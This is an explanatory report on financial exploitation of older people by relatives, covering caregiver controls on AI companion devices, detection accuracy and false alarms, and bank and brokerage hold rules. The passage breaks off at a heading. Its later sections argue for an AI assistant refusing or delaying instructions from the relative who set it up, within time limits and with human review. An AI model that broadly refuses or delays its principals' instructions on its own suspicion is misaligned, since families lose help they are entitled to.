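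JubileeTV also has a feature, Drop In, that lets a relative watch and listen through the box without being seen or heard. Nothing appears on the older person's screen, according to JubileeTV's *Drop In*, though a small light on the box turns green. A caseworker investigating suspected theft may wait until the son is out before asking his mother about money, but he could listen from his office through Drop In. The app would already have shown him that two people were in the room. The camera cover blocks only the picture. The box has a separate microphone switch, but Drop In can also listen through the microphone in the remote control. It would be safer to talk in another room, without the remote.

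ElliQ gives the user more say over what her family learns. According to its website, it shares information with relatives only if she explicitly tells it to. In AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health*, Skuler, speaking for the robot's maker, describes a woman who repeatedly told ElliQ that she felt unwell. The robot asked her permission to tell her contact person, and she went to hospital, where doctors found that a urinary infection had become sepsis.

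An older person's permission protects her less when her contact person is the one exploiting her. ElliQ's page for families describes a "caregiver" as a primary contact with access to the full caregiver app, and a son who brings her the robot is an obvious choice. She might agree to let him see everything because he asked nicely or does her shopping.

Intuition Robotics, which makes the ElliQ assistant, can alert someone without going through the relative who set it up. The *ElliQ Privacy Policy* (2025) allows the company to share a user's information, with or without telling her, if it believes in good faith that this will help protect her property or safety. The company has no obligation to do so, and the policy does not say whom it would tell.

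Some assistants let a relative control the older person's contact list. On the television version of Joy, the caregiver manages the "Favorites", the people who can call or message the older person. ONSCREEN's *Using the Caregiver Tab* urges the caregiver to invite at least two or three others to reduce the older person's loneliness. JubileeTV's admins can remove contacts, including other admins. With ElliQ, the older person can add contacts by voice.

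Restricting contacts can protect an older person from fraud. The start-up Vival Ventures sells Caring Owls, which lets only approved callers reach someone with cognitive decline, according to the company's *Terms of Use* (2026). This should stop most strangers selling fake investments. But the relative who approves the callers could also leave out his sister, or a neighbour who has noticed that the house is cold.

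Removing the sister from a television app does little to isolate the mother if she still has an ordinary phone. It does much more if every call and text goes through the same filter, as with Caring Owls. Some phone services without an AI companion offer similar control. teleCalm's app lets a caregiver review the older person's calls, listen to her voicemails, and get a notification if she calls the emergency services. If her bank left a message about an odd withdrawal, the caregiver might hear it before she did.

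**Spending and account access.** JubileeTV's table of permissions includes nothing that would let a relative pay bills or move money. An ElliQ user can buy extra services, such as transport, through the device, which shows her the price before she orders.

The subscription itself poses a smaller risk. When JubileeTV's primary admin hands the role to someone else, JubileeTV keeps charging the card on file until somebody replaces it. That avoids interrupting the service, but if the card belongs to the older person, she may keep paying for something she doesn't know about. At about $29 a month, the loss would be minor compared with what a relative can take with her bank card.

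An AI agent that can act on an older person's accounts would be more serious. The Axios article describes agents that could order goods or a ride for older people who avoid technology. A relative who connected such an agent to his mother's bank could make payments to himself that look like her own requests. But a relative who already has her bank card doesn't need an AI agent to steal from her. The settings on today's AI companions would be more useful to him for learning that she suspects something, or for keeping her from talking to someone who might help.

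### Technical control and legal authority

According to JubileeTV, "Most families treat a Power of Attorney (POA) as the Primary Admin". This is often sensible, but it can make technical control and legal authority look like the same thing. An admin can change what the system does because he has the right login, but the login does not give him the legal right to make decisions about the older person's money on her behalf.

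Paying for an AI assistant does not give a relative authority over the older person's money. A son who pays $29 a month for his mother's JubileeTV can cancel the subscription, but he cannot decide that she will lend him $5,000. Ticking a box to confirm that he has legal authority over her affairs does not give him that authority if he lacks it.

A power of attorney gives authority only within its terms and subject to the holder's fiduciary duty. The mother can still make her own decisions while she has the capacity to do so. A document that lets her son run her bank account does not obviously let him listen to her conversations with visitors or choose who may phone her.

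Control of the assistant and legal authority over the older person's finances can also belong to different people. Suppose a mother has given her daughter power of attorney, but the daughter lives far away, so the son who lives nearby sets up the assistant. He writes in its settings that he handles their mother's finances. This is wrong, but the assistant has only his word for it. The daughter may not have access to the settings, and on JubileeTV her brother could delete her from the account.

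None of these makers' pages describes checking a relative's power of attorney. An AI company's ranking of instructions cannot establish who has a right to the money either. OpenAI's chain of command, for instance, puts the company's own rules above developers' instructions, and developers' instructions above users'. An assistant can reasonably take the admin's word for when to remind his mother about her tablets, but if he says she has agreed to sell her house, his login is not evidence that she did.

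### How much control older people want

Older people want some help from their families, but they also want considerable control over what their families learn. Larubbio and colleagues report that older adults in one study of voice assistants for health wanted to control whether the assistant revealed sensitive information when someone untrustworthy was nearby. They also suggested sharing data only with people who need it. They saw some value in asking an assistant about drug use, sex, isolation or dementia, which they might not want to discuss with relatives. A setting that sends relatives the whole conversation would defeat the purpose of asking the assistant instead.

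*Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (An, 2025) divides autonomy into four kinds, concerning decisions, goals, control, and the social effects of using an AI agent around other people. This helps explain why an older person can accept help without giving up her independence. She may gladly let her son run the settings because she hates menus, and still expect to make her own decisions about money.

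Her wishes may also change as she ages. In a 2024 study that the same review describes, Chang and colleagues showed older adults storyboards of an assistant sharing information in various situations and asked whom it should work for. Participants wanted it to preserve the older person's control for as long as possible, and to share more with others if her health declined.

Sharing more with a relative as an older person's health declines seems right for most families. A daughter can't arrange care for a father with advancing dementia if his assistant doesn't tell her about his falls. But a dishonest relative would also get more information just as the older person is becoming less able to notice missing money. It also matters who decides that her health has declined. If the relative who sets up the assistant can decide this alone, he could take it over by calling her confused. The review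 describes the storyboards as about caregiving, so the participants' answers may not show what they would want if the caregiver were stealing.

*Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent* (2025), a study of adults with and without cognitive impairment, expects an assistant to start advising adult children as they take over more of an older person's care, while still advocating for the older person. The study suggests that the assistant may need to learn when to keep her secrets and when to reveal something against her wishes for her own safety, but it leaves open how to balance the two roles. If she tells the assistant that the son it advises is taking her money, telling him what she said would be the wrong way to protect her.

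## How reliably exploitation can be recognised from outside

Bank tellers and AI assistants see only some of the dealings between an older person and the relative who handles her money, and much of what they see looks the same whether the relative is helping her or stealing from her. Regulators publish warning signs for bank staff, and researchers have built questionnaires and AI systems to detect exploitation, but little of this work deals specifically with relatives.

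### The warning signs that bank staff learn

Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Interagency Statement on Elder Financial Exploitation* sets out US regulators' guidance for banks. It lists possible signs of exploitation, including unusual behaviour by an older customer or their caregiver, and large, unexpected wire transfers from accounts with no history of them. It refers banks to a 2022 FinCEN advisory for more examples. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Reporting of Suspected Elder Financial Exploitation by Financial Institutions* (2019) recommends that banks include such signs in staff training.

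The table shows the main signs that could involve a relative. The last comes from a research questionnaire, and the rest are in FinCEN's advisory. FinCEN cautions that no single sign is decisive and gives no error rates, so the right-hand column is a judgement about how much more often each sign would appear in a family where someone is stealing than in an honest one.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | How well it separates theft from help |
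|---|---|---|
| A relative starts handling her transactions | She can no longer get to the bank | Poorly |
| Withdrawals become larger or more frequent | She has hired an aide or repaired the roof | Poorly |
| Her power of attorney passes to someone else | The previous holder has moved away or fallen ill | Poorly |
| A relative answers for her and won't leave her side | She is deaf, anxious or forgetful | Somewhat |
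| Bills go unpaid although she has the money | The relative is disorganised | Somewhat |
| She seems afraid of him, or fears a nursing home if she doesn't pay him | She has misunderstood a talk about her care | Fairly well |
| Someone has redirected her pension for his own benefit | He pays her bills from it and has the receipts | Fairly well |

When a parent becomes frail, almost any family will have a new helper, higher spending and perhaps a new power of attorney, so these changes are poor evidence of theft. A mismatch between the stated use of the money and what gets paid is better evidence. If a son withdraws $1,200 a month "for bills" and the heating company has cut his mother off, honest help no longer explains the withdrawals. Only someone who knows about both the withdrawals and the heating can notice this.

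Relatives who are protecting an older person can also look like exploiters. *I Don't Think It's a Scam* (Wang, Vu and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,082 Reddit posts about elder scams, along with posts from a Chinese forum. Relatives had spotted the scam in 74.4% of the Reddit posts. In 68% of the posts that recorded the older person's reaction, that person resisted the warning or stayed involved. Families who met such resistance more often reported monitoring the older person's phone or taking over their finances. A woman caught in a romance scam could truthfully tell an assistant that her daughter reads her messages, has taken her bank card and won't let her talk to the man she loves.

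Isolation may be a somewhat better sign. In the same Reddit data, it appeared in 21% of posts about exploitation by caregivers or relatives and in 6% of posts overall. These figures compare one kind of exploitation with others, so they don't measure how often honest families keep people away.

### Trained professionals and questionnaires

Training can help people catch more exploitation without making them better at telling it from innocent behaviour. In *Identifying and enhancing risk thresholds in the detection of elder financial abuse*, Harries, Yang and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 154 British students of medicine, social work and related professions to online training or no training. Both groups judged short case descriptions. After training, students caught 85% of the high-risk cases, up from 67%, but their false-alarm rate also rose, from 41% to 44%. The untrained students caught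 69% both times, while their false-alarm rate fell from 44% to 33%.

By the end, the trained students scored 0.76 at telling the two sorts of case apart and the untrained students scored 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The training had mostly made students readier to say "at risk". That may be worthwhile when so much exploitation goes unnoticed, but it means more mistaken suspicions.

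The study measured agreement with 33 experienced professionals, because nobody knew whether abuse was really occurring in each case. A case counted as high-risk if the professionals were unusually sure that it was. Their average certainty across the first 28 cases was about 71 out of 100, so even the "low-risk" cases were fairly suspicious. The false alarm rate would probably be far lower than 44% among ordinary families.

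Research on risk profiles has the opposite limitation, because it often leaves out people who haven't been abused. Burnett, Xia and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Elder Financial Exploitation Victimization*, analysed abuse cases that adult protective services in Texas confirmed between 2009 and 2014. Financial variables best distinguished exploitation from other abuse. When exploitation occurred alongside another form of abuse, the most important predictors included other people's alcohol or drug use, foreclosure and inadequate medical supplies. These findings could help a caseworker who already knows that something is wrong, but they can't show how common the same problems are where there is no abuse.

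Questionnaires rely on the older person's own answers. The Older Adult Financial Exploitation Measure has 30 questions about the past year, such as whether money has disappeared without explanation. According to *Psychological, social, and health-related factors predict risk for financial exploitation*, "no" scores 0, "suspected" 1 and "yes" 2, and major thefts count three times as much as a relative's sense of entitlement. The measure can detect only what the victim has noticed, and many victims in the Virginia study had noticed nothing.

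The psychologist Peter Lichtenberg and his colleagues developed scales that ask about a person's financial decisions and worries. *A scoping review of financial decision-making measures in midlife and beyond* rated his long scale the most comprehensive measure it found, but an examiner administered it in every study reviewed. A shorter version covers a single real transaction. Campbell and Lichtenberg (2019) gave it to 73 healthy people and 45 with cognitive impairment in *THE LFDSS DETECTS HIGH-RISK FINANCIAL DECISION-MAKING IN COGNITIVELY VULNERABLE OLDER ADULTS*, and the impaired group scored above the high-risk cut-off more often. A high score may therefore mean that a person is vulnerable to exploitation even if no one is exploiting them.

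Hall and colleagues describe a test of a related 17-question scale on 242 people, 78 of whom had confirmed exploitation. The scale's accuracy score of 0.82 means that a randomly chosen victim would score higher than a randomly chosen non-victim 82% of the time. But the victims had already lost money, which may be why they were worried about money.

A fairer test is to ask the questions first and then see who reports fraud. *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization* (Leguizamon, Lichtenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports on 304 Americans, average age 62, who answered six such questions in 2018. By 2022, 19 of them had reported being victims of fraud. The highest-scoring third of the sample included 12 of the 19 (63%), but also 29% of the people who reported no fraud. Only 13% of the high scorers went on to report fraud, about twice the rate in the whole sample. The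 survey asked about fraud in general, and a mother might not call her son's withdrawals fraud.

Short general screeners can miss most cases. *Measuring Utility of VASS Elder Mistreatment Screener* (Tuseth, Dong and Bergren, 2021) compared a ten-question screener with a detailed questionnaire among 3,157 older Chinese Americans. The screener missed 57% of those who reported mistreatment on the questionnaire.

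### What AI systems have detected so far

Recent AI studies cover scams by strangers, simulated payments and risky questions to chatbots. None appears to measure how well a system recognises theft by a relative.

*Medication-Aware Financial Exploitation Detection for Alzheimer's Patients Using Edge-Aware Interaction Risk Modeling* (Akter, Al Amin and colleagues, 2026) simulated 30,855 transactions by 180 people with Alzheimer's disease and labelled about 4% of the transactions as exploitation. A model that used only payment data caught 58% of the exploitation in the test data, and 44% of its flags were right. A version that weighed payments differently when the person had missed medication caught 64%, but only 39% of its flags were right.

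Every exploitative payment in the simulation went to an unfamiliar payee. A model trained on this data could easily overlook exploitation by a familiar one, such as a son whose mother has paid him $200 a month for years and starts paying him $900. The study also suggests that caregivers review risky payments, but if the caregiver is the thief, the review would alert him that someone is monitoring the payments.

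In *Incremental Risk Assessment of Progressive Elder Financial Scams*, Ghafariasl, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to score the risk of a scam from 0 to 10 after each exchange in a conversation, which is closer to the evidence an assistant has. The best model was off by 1.56 points on average. But ChatGPT wrote the conversations, another language model supplied the reference scores, and the scams involved fake investments, charities and technical support. A daughter exploiting her parent doesn't need to impersonate anyone or invent an emergency, so such a model would have few signs to detect.

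Other systems look for anything dangerous to an older user. In *GrandGuard*, Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a test set of chatbot prompts covering 50 types of risk, from unsafe medication to financial scams. Their best filter caught 96.3% of the unsafe prompts, and 96.1% of its flags were correct. They note that the test may not fully reflect the risks when an older person uses a chatbot through a caregiver. A second version lets caregivers write the safety rules, so a dishonest caregiver could presumably weaken them.

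An AI system can be good at recognising that someone is talking about abuse without being able to determine whether the abuse happened. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) describes a filter that caught 98.5% of the abuse cases in its test conversations and wrongly flagged 2.2% of the others. Such a filter would presumably flag a clearly worded false accusation of theft as readily as a true one.

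Even recognising the topic can be hard. When Wang and colleagues had a language model pick out Reddit posts about elder scams, it found 94% of them, but only 59% of the posts it picked were relevant. *Shortchanged* (Bhattacharya, Lee and colleagues, 2024) studied financial abuse by intimate partners, who, like relatives, often have legitimate access to the victim's money. The researchers searched 973,860 consumer complaints for words about partners near words about financial abuse, and human reviewers kept 288 of the 1,179 matches. The researchers then used language models to find similar complaints, but people still had to check the results and found it difficult to separate financial abuse from fraud and harassment.

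### What a bank sees and what an assistant hears

A bank has years of records showing the amount, date and payee of each payment and who authorised it. It can see that $2,600 now leaves an account every month, but often can't tell whether the money pays for an aide or a son's car. The older person may mention to an assistant that an aide comes every morning. The assistant may also learn whether the older person knows about the payments and is happy with them. But it can't check what she says about the money unless someone connects it to her accounts.

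*The WALLET Study*, a project on early memory loss and personal finance, shows how much information a careful judgement needs. The researchers reviewed each person's current account and interviewed them. A personal finance expert, a social worker and a clinical psychologist then had to agree on whether exploitation had occurred. Even so, they could not reliably establish how much money people had lost.

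An assistant usually hears only the older person's side of the story, and that person may be confused. Suppose a woman with dementia hides her purse from burglars and forgets where she put it. Her daughter was the only visitor that day, so she sincerely believes her daughter took it and says so. If she reports a different object missing each day, including a coat she gave away years ago, memory trouble is the more likely explanation. A statement like "I had $40,000 in the spring and the bank says I have $900" is more worrying, because a bank statement can confirm or refute it.

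An accusation is weaker evidence when the person making it is confused, but it can still be true. People with dementia are easier to steal from, and a woman who gets the date and the amount wrong may be right that her nephew is taking her money. None of the detection studies measured how often such accusations are false.

Instructions from whoever set up the assistant may not show whether exploitation is happening either, since an honest relative and a thief could both write that the older person imagines thefts. An instruction to hide a particular transaction from her, such as the sale of her house, is more suspicious, but some families keep such a sale from a parent with advanced dementia because the news would upset her again every day.

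Quarrels between siblings create another kind of false accusation. A sister who lives far away sees the $2,600 monthly payments on their mother's bank statement and tells her that the brother is stealing the money. In fact he is using it to pay the aide. When the mother repeats the accusation to her assistant, it sounds like a victim's own report. The sister may sincerely believe it, or she may want to take over the power of attorney. Such accusations can also be true, since a sibling who looks at the statements is well placed to notice theft. Asking the mother what she has seen herself would at least show whether she has evidence of her own or is only repeating what her daughter told her.

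### Why many flags would be wrong

In *Evaluating the Hebrew version of the financial exploitation vulnerability scale*, Weissberger, Engel and colleagues (2026) name low base rates as one reason exploitation is hard to assess. The base rate is the share of households in which exploitation is happening. When it is low, even a small error rate among honest families can produce more false flags than correct ones.

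Suppose, hypothetically, that relatives have set up assistants in 10,000 households and that 5% of these households involve exploitation. The assistants flag 80% of the households with exploitation and 5% of the rest. They therefore correctly flag 400 of the 500 households with exploitation and wrongly flag 475 of the other 9,500, so 46% of the 875 flags are right. The second column repeats the calculation with exploitation in 1% of households.

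| | Exploitation in 5% of households | Exploitation in 1% of households |
|---|---|---|
| Households with exploitation | 500 | 100 |
| Households without it | 9,500 | 9,900 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 80 |
| False alarms | 475 | 495 |
| Cases missed | 100 | 20 |
| Share of flags that are right | 46% | 14% |

The assistant is equally accurate in both columns, but a flag is much less likely to be correct in the second. The surveys of older people found rates closer to the 1% column, though the rate may be much higher among people with dementia.

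The assumed accuracy is also optimistic. Even if exploitation occurred in 5% of households, an assistant as accurate as the questionnaire Leguizamon and colleagues tested would be right in only about 10% of its flags. The filter by Fan and colleagues scored far better, but on a test set built so that half the prompts were unsafe. If only 1% were unsafe and the filter's error rates stayed the same, about one flag in five would be right.

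Repeated checking can produce many more false alarms. Suppose the assistant makes a fresh judgement every month, with a 5% chance of wrongly flagging an honest family each time, and its mistakes are independent. Over a year, 46% of honest families would get at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹²). Among 10,000 households with exploitation in 5%, the assistant would catch practically all 500 cases but also flag about 4,370 honest families, so only 10% of the flagged households would involve exploitation. With exploitation in 1%, the share would be 2%. An assistant that checked every day would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 7,000 per check to keep the yearly rate at 5%.

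It would help to wait for two flags from independent checks before treating a case as serious. If exploitation occurs in 5% of 10,000 households, two checks would both flag 320 of the 500 real cases and only about 24 honest families, so 93% of the double flags would be right. The other 180 real cases would be missed. But two checks are rarely independent when they rely on the same person's account. If a mother's dementia makes her accuse her son every month, the twelfth accusation adds almost no evidence to the first. A bank statement that contradicts the son's account would add much more.

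A flag that is right 14% of the time is no basis for an accusation, because 86 of every 100 accused relatives would be innocent, and a mistaken report can do harm. But exploitation is still 14 times as likely in a flagged household as in the whole group, so ignoring the flag would also be a mistake. Asking a question does little harm if the relative is honest. The assistant could ask, "Who helps you with the bank, and are you happy with how it works?" A relative who later reads the conversation will see an ordinary question and no sign of suspicion.

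Her answer is new evidence. She might say that she goes through the statements with her son every month, which would make theft less likely. Or she might say that she has asked for a statement three times and he has refused. If the second answer is five times as common when a relative is stealing as when he isn't, the chance of exploitation rises from 14% to about 45%. That would be a good reason to help her get a statement from the bank herself, though it would still be slightly more likely that her son had done nothing wrong.

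## Refusing or delaying a suspicious instruction

Suppose a bank manager thinks there is a 45% chance that a son is stealing from his mother, and the son asks to withdraw $9,000 of her money. The manager has too little evidence to accuse him, but handing over the cash would be rash. She can refuse, or delay the payment while she finds out more. A delay means the son gets the money a week late if he is honest, but it keeps the money in his mother's account if he isn't. Victims rarely recover stolen money, as the Virginia cases showed.

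Refusing a payment is separate from reporting the son to the police or adult protective services. American law often links the two, because many of the laws that let a bank delay a payment also require it to report its suspicion.

### FINRA Rule 2165

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. Its Rule 2165 lets a firm temporarily hold a transaction while it looks into suspected exploitation. According to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 17-11* (2017), the rule covered only payments and transfers out of an account when it took effect in February 2018. The amended text in FINRA's *Attachment A* (2022) also covers trades, so a firm can now hold a suspicious sale of shares before there is any cash to send.

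Suppose a 78-year-old woman has a brokerage account and her son holds her power of attorney. He tells the firm to sell $60,000 of her shares and send the money to his own account.

The firm first checks that the rule covers her. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026) explains that the rule covers everyone aged 65 or over. It also covers younger adults if the firm reasonably believes that a mental or physical impairment leaves them unable to protect their own interests.

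Next, the firm must reasonably believe, but doesn't have to prove, that someone has exploited her, is exploiting her, or has tried or will try to. The son's power of attorney alone wouldn't support this belief, but a large transfer to himself might if he also refuses to let the firm speak to her. An ordinary adviser can't impose the hold alone. The firm's written procedures must list the job titles of the people who can, all of whom must work in a supervisory, compliance or legal role.

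The firm must explain the hold within two business days, so by Wednesday, to everyone authorised to use the account and to any trusted contact, a person the customer has named in advance for such situations. It may leave out anyone who is unavailable or who it reasonably believes is involved in the exploitation, so it phones the mother and not the son. The son will find out when the money doesn't arrive, but the exception gives the firm a chance to talk to his mother first.

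*FINRA's Expansion of Safeguards to Prevent the Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults*, a guide by the law firm Moore & Van Allen, explains that the firm placing the hold must also review the facts immediately. How long the hold can last depends on what it finds and whether it reports the matter.

| Total length of hold | Condition |
|---|---|
| Up to 15 business days (3 weeks) | The firm reasonably believes there is exploitation |
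| Up to 25 business days (5 weeks) | Its internal review supports that belief |
| Up to 55 business days (11 weeks) | It has reported the matter to a state regulator, agency or court, and still believes it |
| Longer | A state agency or court extends the hold |

For the first 25 business days, the rule lets the firm protect the mother without reporting her son to anyone, though state law may require an earlier report. The rule doesn't require firms to place a hold, but it protects those that do from being found in breach of certain other FINRA rules.

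An eleven-week hold can be too short. In a 2020 FINRA survey, about 53% of firms had been unable to resolve a matter within 25 business days, and 59% of respondents said such matters took 51 to 100 business days on average. In August 2026, FINRA (2026) asked the SEC to let firms extend holds to 145 business days, about 29 weeks, when the authorities need more time. The SEC generally has up to 240 days after publication to decide on such a request, according to FINRA's *Regulatory Policy Agenda* (2026).

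### State laws for banks

Rule 2165 covers brokerage accounts, but a relative who steals is more likely to start with the current account. Whether a bank may hold a suspicious payment depends on the state. Since 2016, many states have passed laws that allow holds, based on a model from the association of state securities regulators. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, most of these laws still applied only to securities firms in 2019. The Altoona Mirror's *Senate OKs bill allowing banks to freeze senior fraud* (2026) reports that Pennsylvania's Senate had just passed a bill for banks by 47 votes to 2, and that at least 33 states had similar laws by October 2026.

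The details differ widely. The table shows six of the laws summarised in the FTC's chart *Financial Institution Transaction Holds*, as of October 2024. Where the last column has "none listed", another state law may still require a report.

| State | First hold | Extension | Report to an authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama | No fixed limit | Not needed | Yes |
| Connecticut | 7 business days | 45 more business days | None listed |
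| Florida | 15 business days | 30 more business days | Yes |
| Minnesota | 15 business days | Up to 25 business days | Yes, within 2 business days |
| Mississippi | 10 calendar days | 10 more days if an agency asks | Yes |
| Nebraska | 30 business days | Possible, no length given | None listed |

In Alabama, a hold lasts until the bank reasonably believes that the payment won't lead to exploitation. Minnesota requires the bank to give notice of a right to appeal. Connecticut lets a bank extend a hold while it decides whether to accept a power of attorney, which is useful when a relative presents a new one and requests a large payment. Banks that must notify the people authorised on an account typically don't have to notify anyone they suspect of exploitation.

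The Pennsylvania bill would allow a bank to hold a payment for seven days and extend the hold by 15 days. The bank would have to notify protective services and the police in certain situations, including when it believes that someone with access to the account, such as a son, is involved.

It is hard to tell how well these laws work. The ABA Foundation's *State 'Hold' Laws and Elder Financial Exploitation Prevention*, published by the charitable arm of the banks' trade association, surveyed 158 banks in September and October 2024. Of the 84 banks in hold-law states that answered the question, half had used their state's law. Among these 42 banks, 43% called it useful in preventing exploitation, and a third thought it was too early to tell. About 40% used it rarely, and more than half wanted longer holds.

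That amounts to a favourable opinion from 18 banks. The foundation doesn't report how much loss the holds prevented or how many held payments turned out to be legitimate. It also doesn't separate theft by relatives from scams by strangers, and holds may work less well against relatives. A hold can give a woman time to discover that her online fiancé doesn't exist, but if her son needs the money, she may still want to give it to him afterward.

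Banks also worry about lawsuits. About 60% of those in states with hold laws thought the law protected them well enough. In California, which had no such law, an executive told the ABA Foundation that freezing money on suspicion could make her bank liable for wrongly refusing to honour cheques. The law professor Prentiss Cox pointed out to AARP that hold laws generally allow a bank to act but don't require it to. A bank worried about being sued can therefore pay out without breaking them.

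### Refusing a power of attorney

A bank can also refuse to deal with the relative at all. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act normally discourages this, because a power of attorney is useless if banks won't honour it. Under section 120 of the model Act, if a bank wrongly rejects a properly acknowledged power of attorney (for example, one signed before a notary), a court may order the bank to accept it and pay the holder's legal costs. Some states apply the section only to documents on the state's standard form.

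The section makes an exception when someone has reported the holder. The bank may refuse the document if it has told adult protective services that it believes in good faith that the holder, or someone working with him, may be abusing, neglecting or exploiting the older person. It may also refuse if it actually knows that someone else, such as a neighbour, has made such a report, but a rumour of one is not enough. The report doesn't have to be right. Virginia similarly lets bank staff refuse or delay an individual transaction if they know of such a report or hold that belief themselves.

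This refusal depends on an accusation, and a sister who makes a report in good faith may have misread the bank statements. The Act sets no end date for the refusal, which can do more damage than a hold. A mother who still has capacity can go on using the account herself, but if she has advanced dementia, there may be nobody left to pay her care home until another holder takes over or a court appoints someone.

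Another exception in Section 120, which requires no report, lets a bank refuse a request if it believes in good faith that the holder has no authority for that act. Suppose a son wants to give himself $20,000 of his mother's money under a document that doesn't mention gifts. The bank can refuse the gift without deciding whether he is stealing, and keep paying the electricity bill on his instructions. When this exception applies, it is probably the fairest ground for refusal.

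### The case of Phyllis Hood

A 2026 Pennsylvania case shows what can happen when a bank keeps making payments. Phyllis Hood, a retired nurse in Beaver County, gave a family friend power of attorney in October 2022. A year later she moved in with the friend, who received $1,400 a month to care for her. According to the Miami Herald's *A lifetime of savings lost* (2026), more than $230,000 went missing from Hood's bank account. The friend pleaded guilty to charges related to the theft.

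Hood's niece said the caregiver took most of the money in about nine months, going to the bank every couple of days and withdrawing between $3,000 and $25,000 at a time. The family said the bank never questioned this. The article doesn't name the bank or give its side. An anonymous tip to the county's office for older people led the family to get involved in January 2025. The court ordered the caregiver to repay $100,000 at $250 a month, which would take more than 33 years. Hood died in May 2026, aged 101.

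A bank that stopped the second or third large withdrawal and spoke to Hood alone might have saved most of the money. But she trusted the caregiver, so she might have told the bank that everything was fine.

Another Pennsylvania bank has refused a withdrawal without a hold law. A branch manager at Dollar Bank told the Miami Herald about an older customer who wanted to withdraw $8,000, most of the money in the account. The customer seemed uneasy and said the money was for a fence, but had no invoice and later gave another employee a different reason. The branch refused, and a few days later the customer came back to thank the staff. Banks are more likely to tell journalists about cases like this than about refusals that blocked a legitimate withdrawal.

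Congress has been considering its own hold law, the Financial Exploitation Prevention Act of 2025. According to Greenberg, it would let mutual funds and their transfer agents, the firms that record who owns the shares, delay paying out an investor's money for up to 15 days. The House passed it 414 to 2 on 25 June 2026, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of June 25, 2026* (2026). In July, it was awaiting action in the Senate, where the companion bill had been in the Banking Committee since September 2025, according to PolicySoup's *Financial Exploitation Prevention Act of 2025*. As of September 2026, there was no record of a Senate vote. The bill wouldn't have helped Hood, because it doesn't cover cash withdrawals from a bank.

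### Insulted customers and unpaid bills

A competent adult is entitled to spend her money badly, and a hold on a transaction makes her explain herself to a bank. Rule 2165 treats a healthy 66-year-old, but not a healthy 64-year-old, as a possible victim. Alexander Yon, an individual investor, warned of "unjustified interference" in *Comments on Regulatory Notice 26-02* (Yon, 2026). The American Securities Association, an industry group, objected to months-long freezes for people who have done nothing wrong, according to InvestmentNews' *American Securities Association urges tweaks to FINRA elder‑fraud proposal*.

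FINRA accepts that some investors will feel this way and that a hold can make them miss an investment or take their business elsewhere, but it can't estimate the cost. Of the 42 banks that had used a hold law, 45% reported negative reactions from customers and 17% reported closed accounts. One fraud analyst told the ABA Foundation that customers often respond better once they realise that someone was trying to defraud them, but that doesn't help customers whose transactions were legitimate.

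The best reply is that age alone never justifies a hold, and that a short delay usually does much less harm than a theft. But whether holds are worthwhile depends on how many are mistaken. Suppose a bank holds 100 payments of $10,000 and only 14 of them are thefts, the same share as in the earlier example where exploitation occurred in 1% of households. If the holds stop half of the thefts, they save $70,000, but they also delay 86 honest families. The savings exceed the losses only if the delay costs each of those families less than about $814. A week's wait for a second-hand car would cost less than that, but missing the deadline to buy a flat could cost far more. A bank should therefore hold a payment only after asking questions that might clear up the suspicion, as the Dollar Bank staff did.

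Holds can also leave bills unpaid. FINRA's approach is to hold the suspicious payment and let the others through. A firm may restrict a whole account only if it can still let legitimate payments, such as regular bills, go through. The rule does not protect the firm for blocking any payment that it doesn't reasonably believe involves exploitation.

This works well for an electricity bill the bank has seen every month for years. A $7,500 payment to a care home is harder because it is large and the payee is new. The bank could phone the home, confirm that the mother lives there, and pay it directly. If her son wants the money sent to his own account so he can pass it on, the bank has a better reason to wait.

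### What an AI assistant can copy

When a bank holds a payment, the money stays in the account, but an AI assistant can refuse or delay only its own actions. If a son who set up his mother's assistant asks it to transfer $5,000 of her money to him, it can decline, but he can still withdraw cash with her card. Refusal protects her more when he needs the assistant to carry out his plan. For example, if he wants it to tell her every morning that she promised Anna the house, it can leave the message out.

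An assistant should delay some requests and refuse others. The $5,000 may be a loan that the mother agreed to last week, so it makes sense to wait and ask her. Repeating a disputed promise to a woman with a poor memory would be wrong even if her son sincerely believed she had made it, and waiting two weeks would not change that.

Any delay needs a time limit, because otherwise a weak suspicion could give the assistant lasting control over a family's money. Two business days might be enough to ask the mother in private, and a person at the company should have to approve anything longer. The delay should also apply only to the suspicious instruction. An assistant that is holding the $5,000 should still remind her about her tablets and pay the gas bill.

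The assistant should give a reason for refusing or delaying an instruction, and the reason must be true. A brokerage firm can explain a hold to the customer without telling the suspect, but a son who set up the assistant may be able to read everything it tells his mother. A general rule that every family sees during set-up would be safer, for example that the assistant checks with the older person before sending more than $1,000 to anyone new. The assistant can then truthfully tell the son that the rule applies to his transfer, without accusing him of anything. A dishonest son could avoid the limit by asking for $900 at a time, so the rule should also cover the total over a month.

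Both the mother and the son should also be able to appeal the hold to a person. A brokerage firm doesn't leave the decision to the adviser who took the call, and an assistant needs a second opinion even more because it may be wrong about most of the families it flags. If the mother has capacity and says in private that she wants to lend the money, the hold should end, even if the loan is unwise.

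The state hold laws protect banks and other financial firms, but usually would not protect a company that only provides an AI assistant. Such a company could reserve the right to delay payments in its terms of service, as FINRA says some brokerage firms already do in their account agreements. But a son who set up and pays for his mother's assistant can respond to a refusal by cancelling it, and she would then lose its reminders and companionship.

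## Notifying a person chosen in advance

A bank or an AI assistant that suspects a relative of stealing from an older person can notify the trusted contact whom that person named in advance. This is a middle course between staying silent, which may let the theft continue, and reporting the relative to the authorities, which may mean accusing an innocent person.

Suppose a brokerage firm notices that a widow's withdrawals have tripled since her son began handling her money. It phones her sister, whom she named as a contact when she opened the account. The sister may explain that an aide now comes every day, or she may know of no reason for the increase and decide to visit. Either way, no agency opens a file on the son. The sister learns something private about the widow's money, but the widow agreed to this in advance.

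### What brokerage firms must ask

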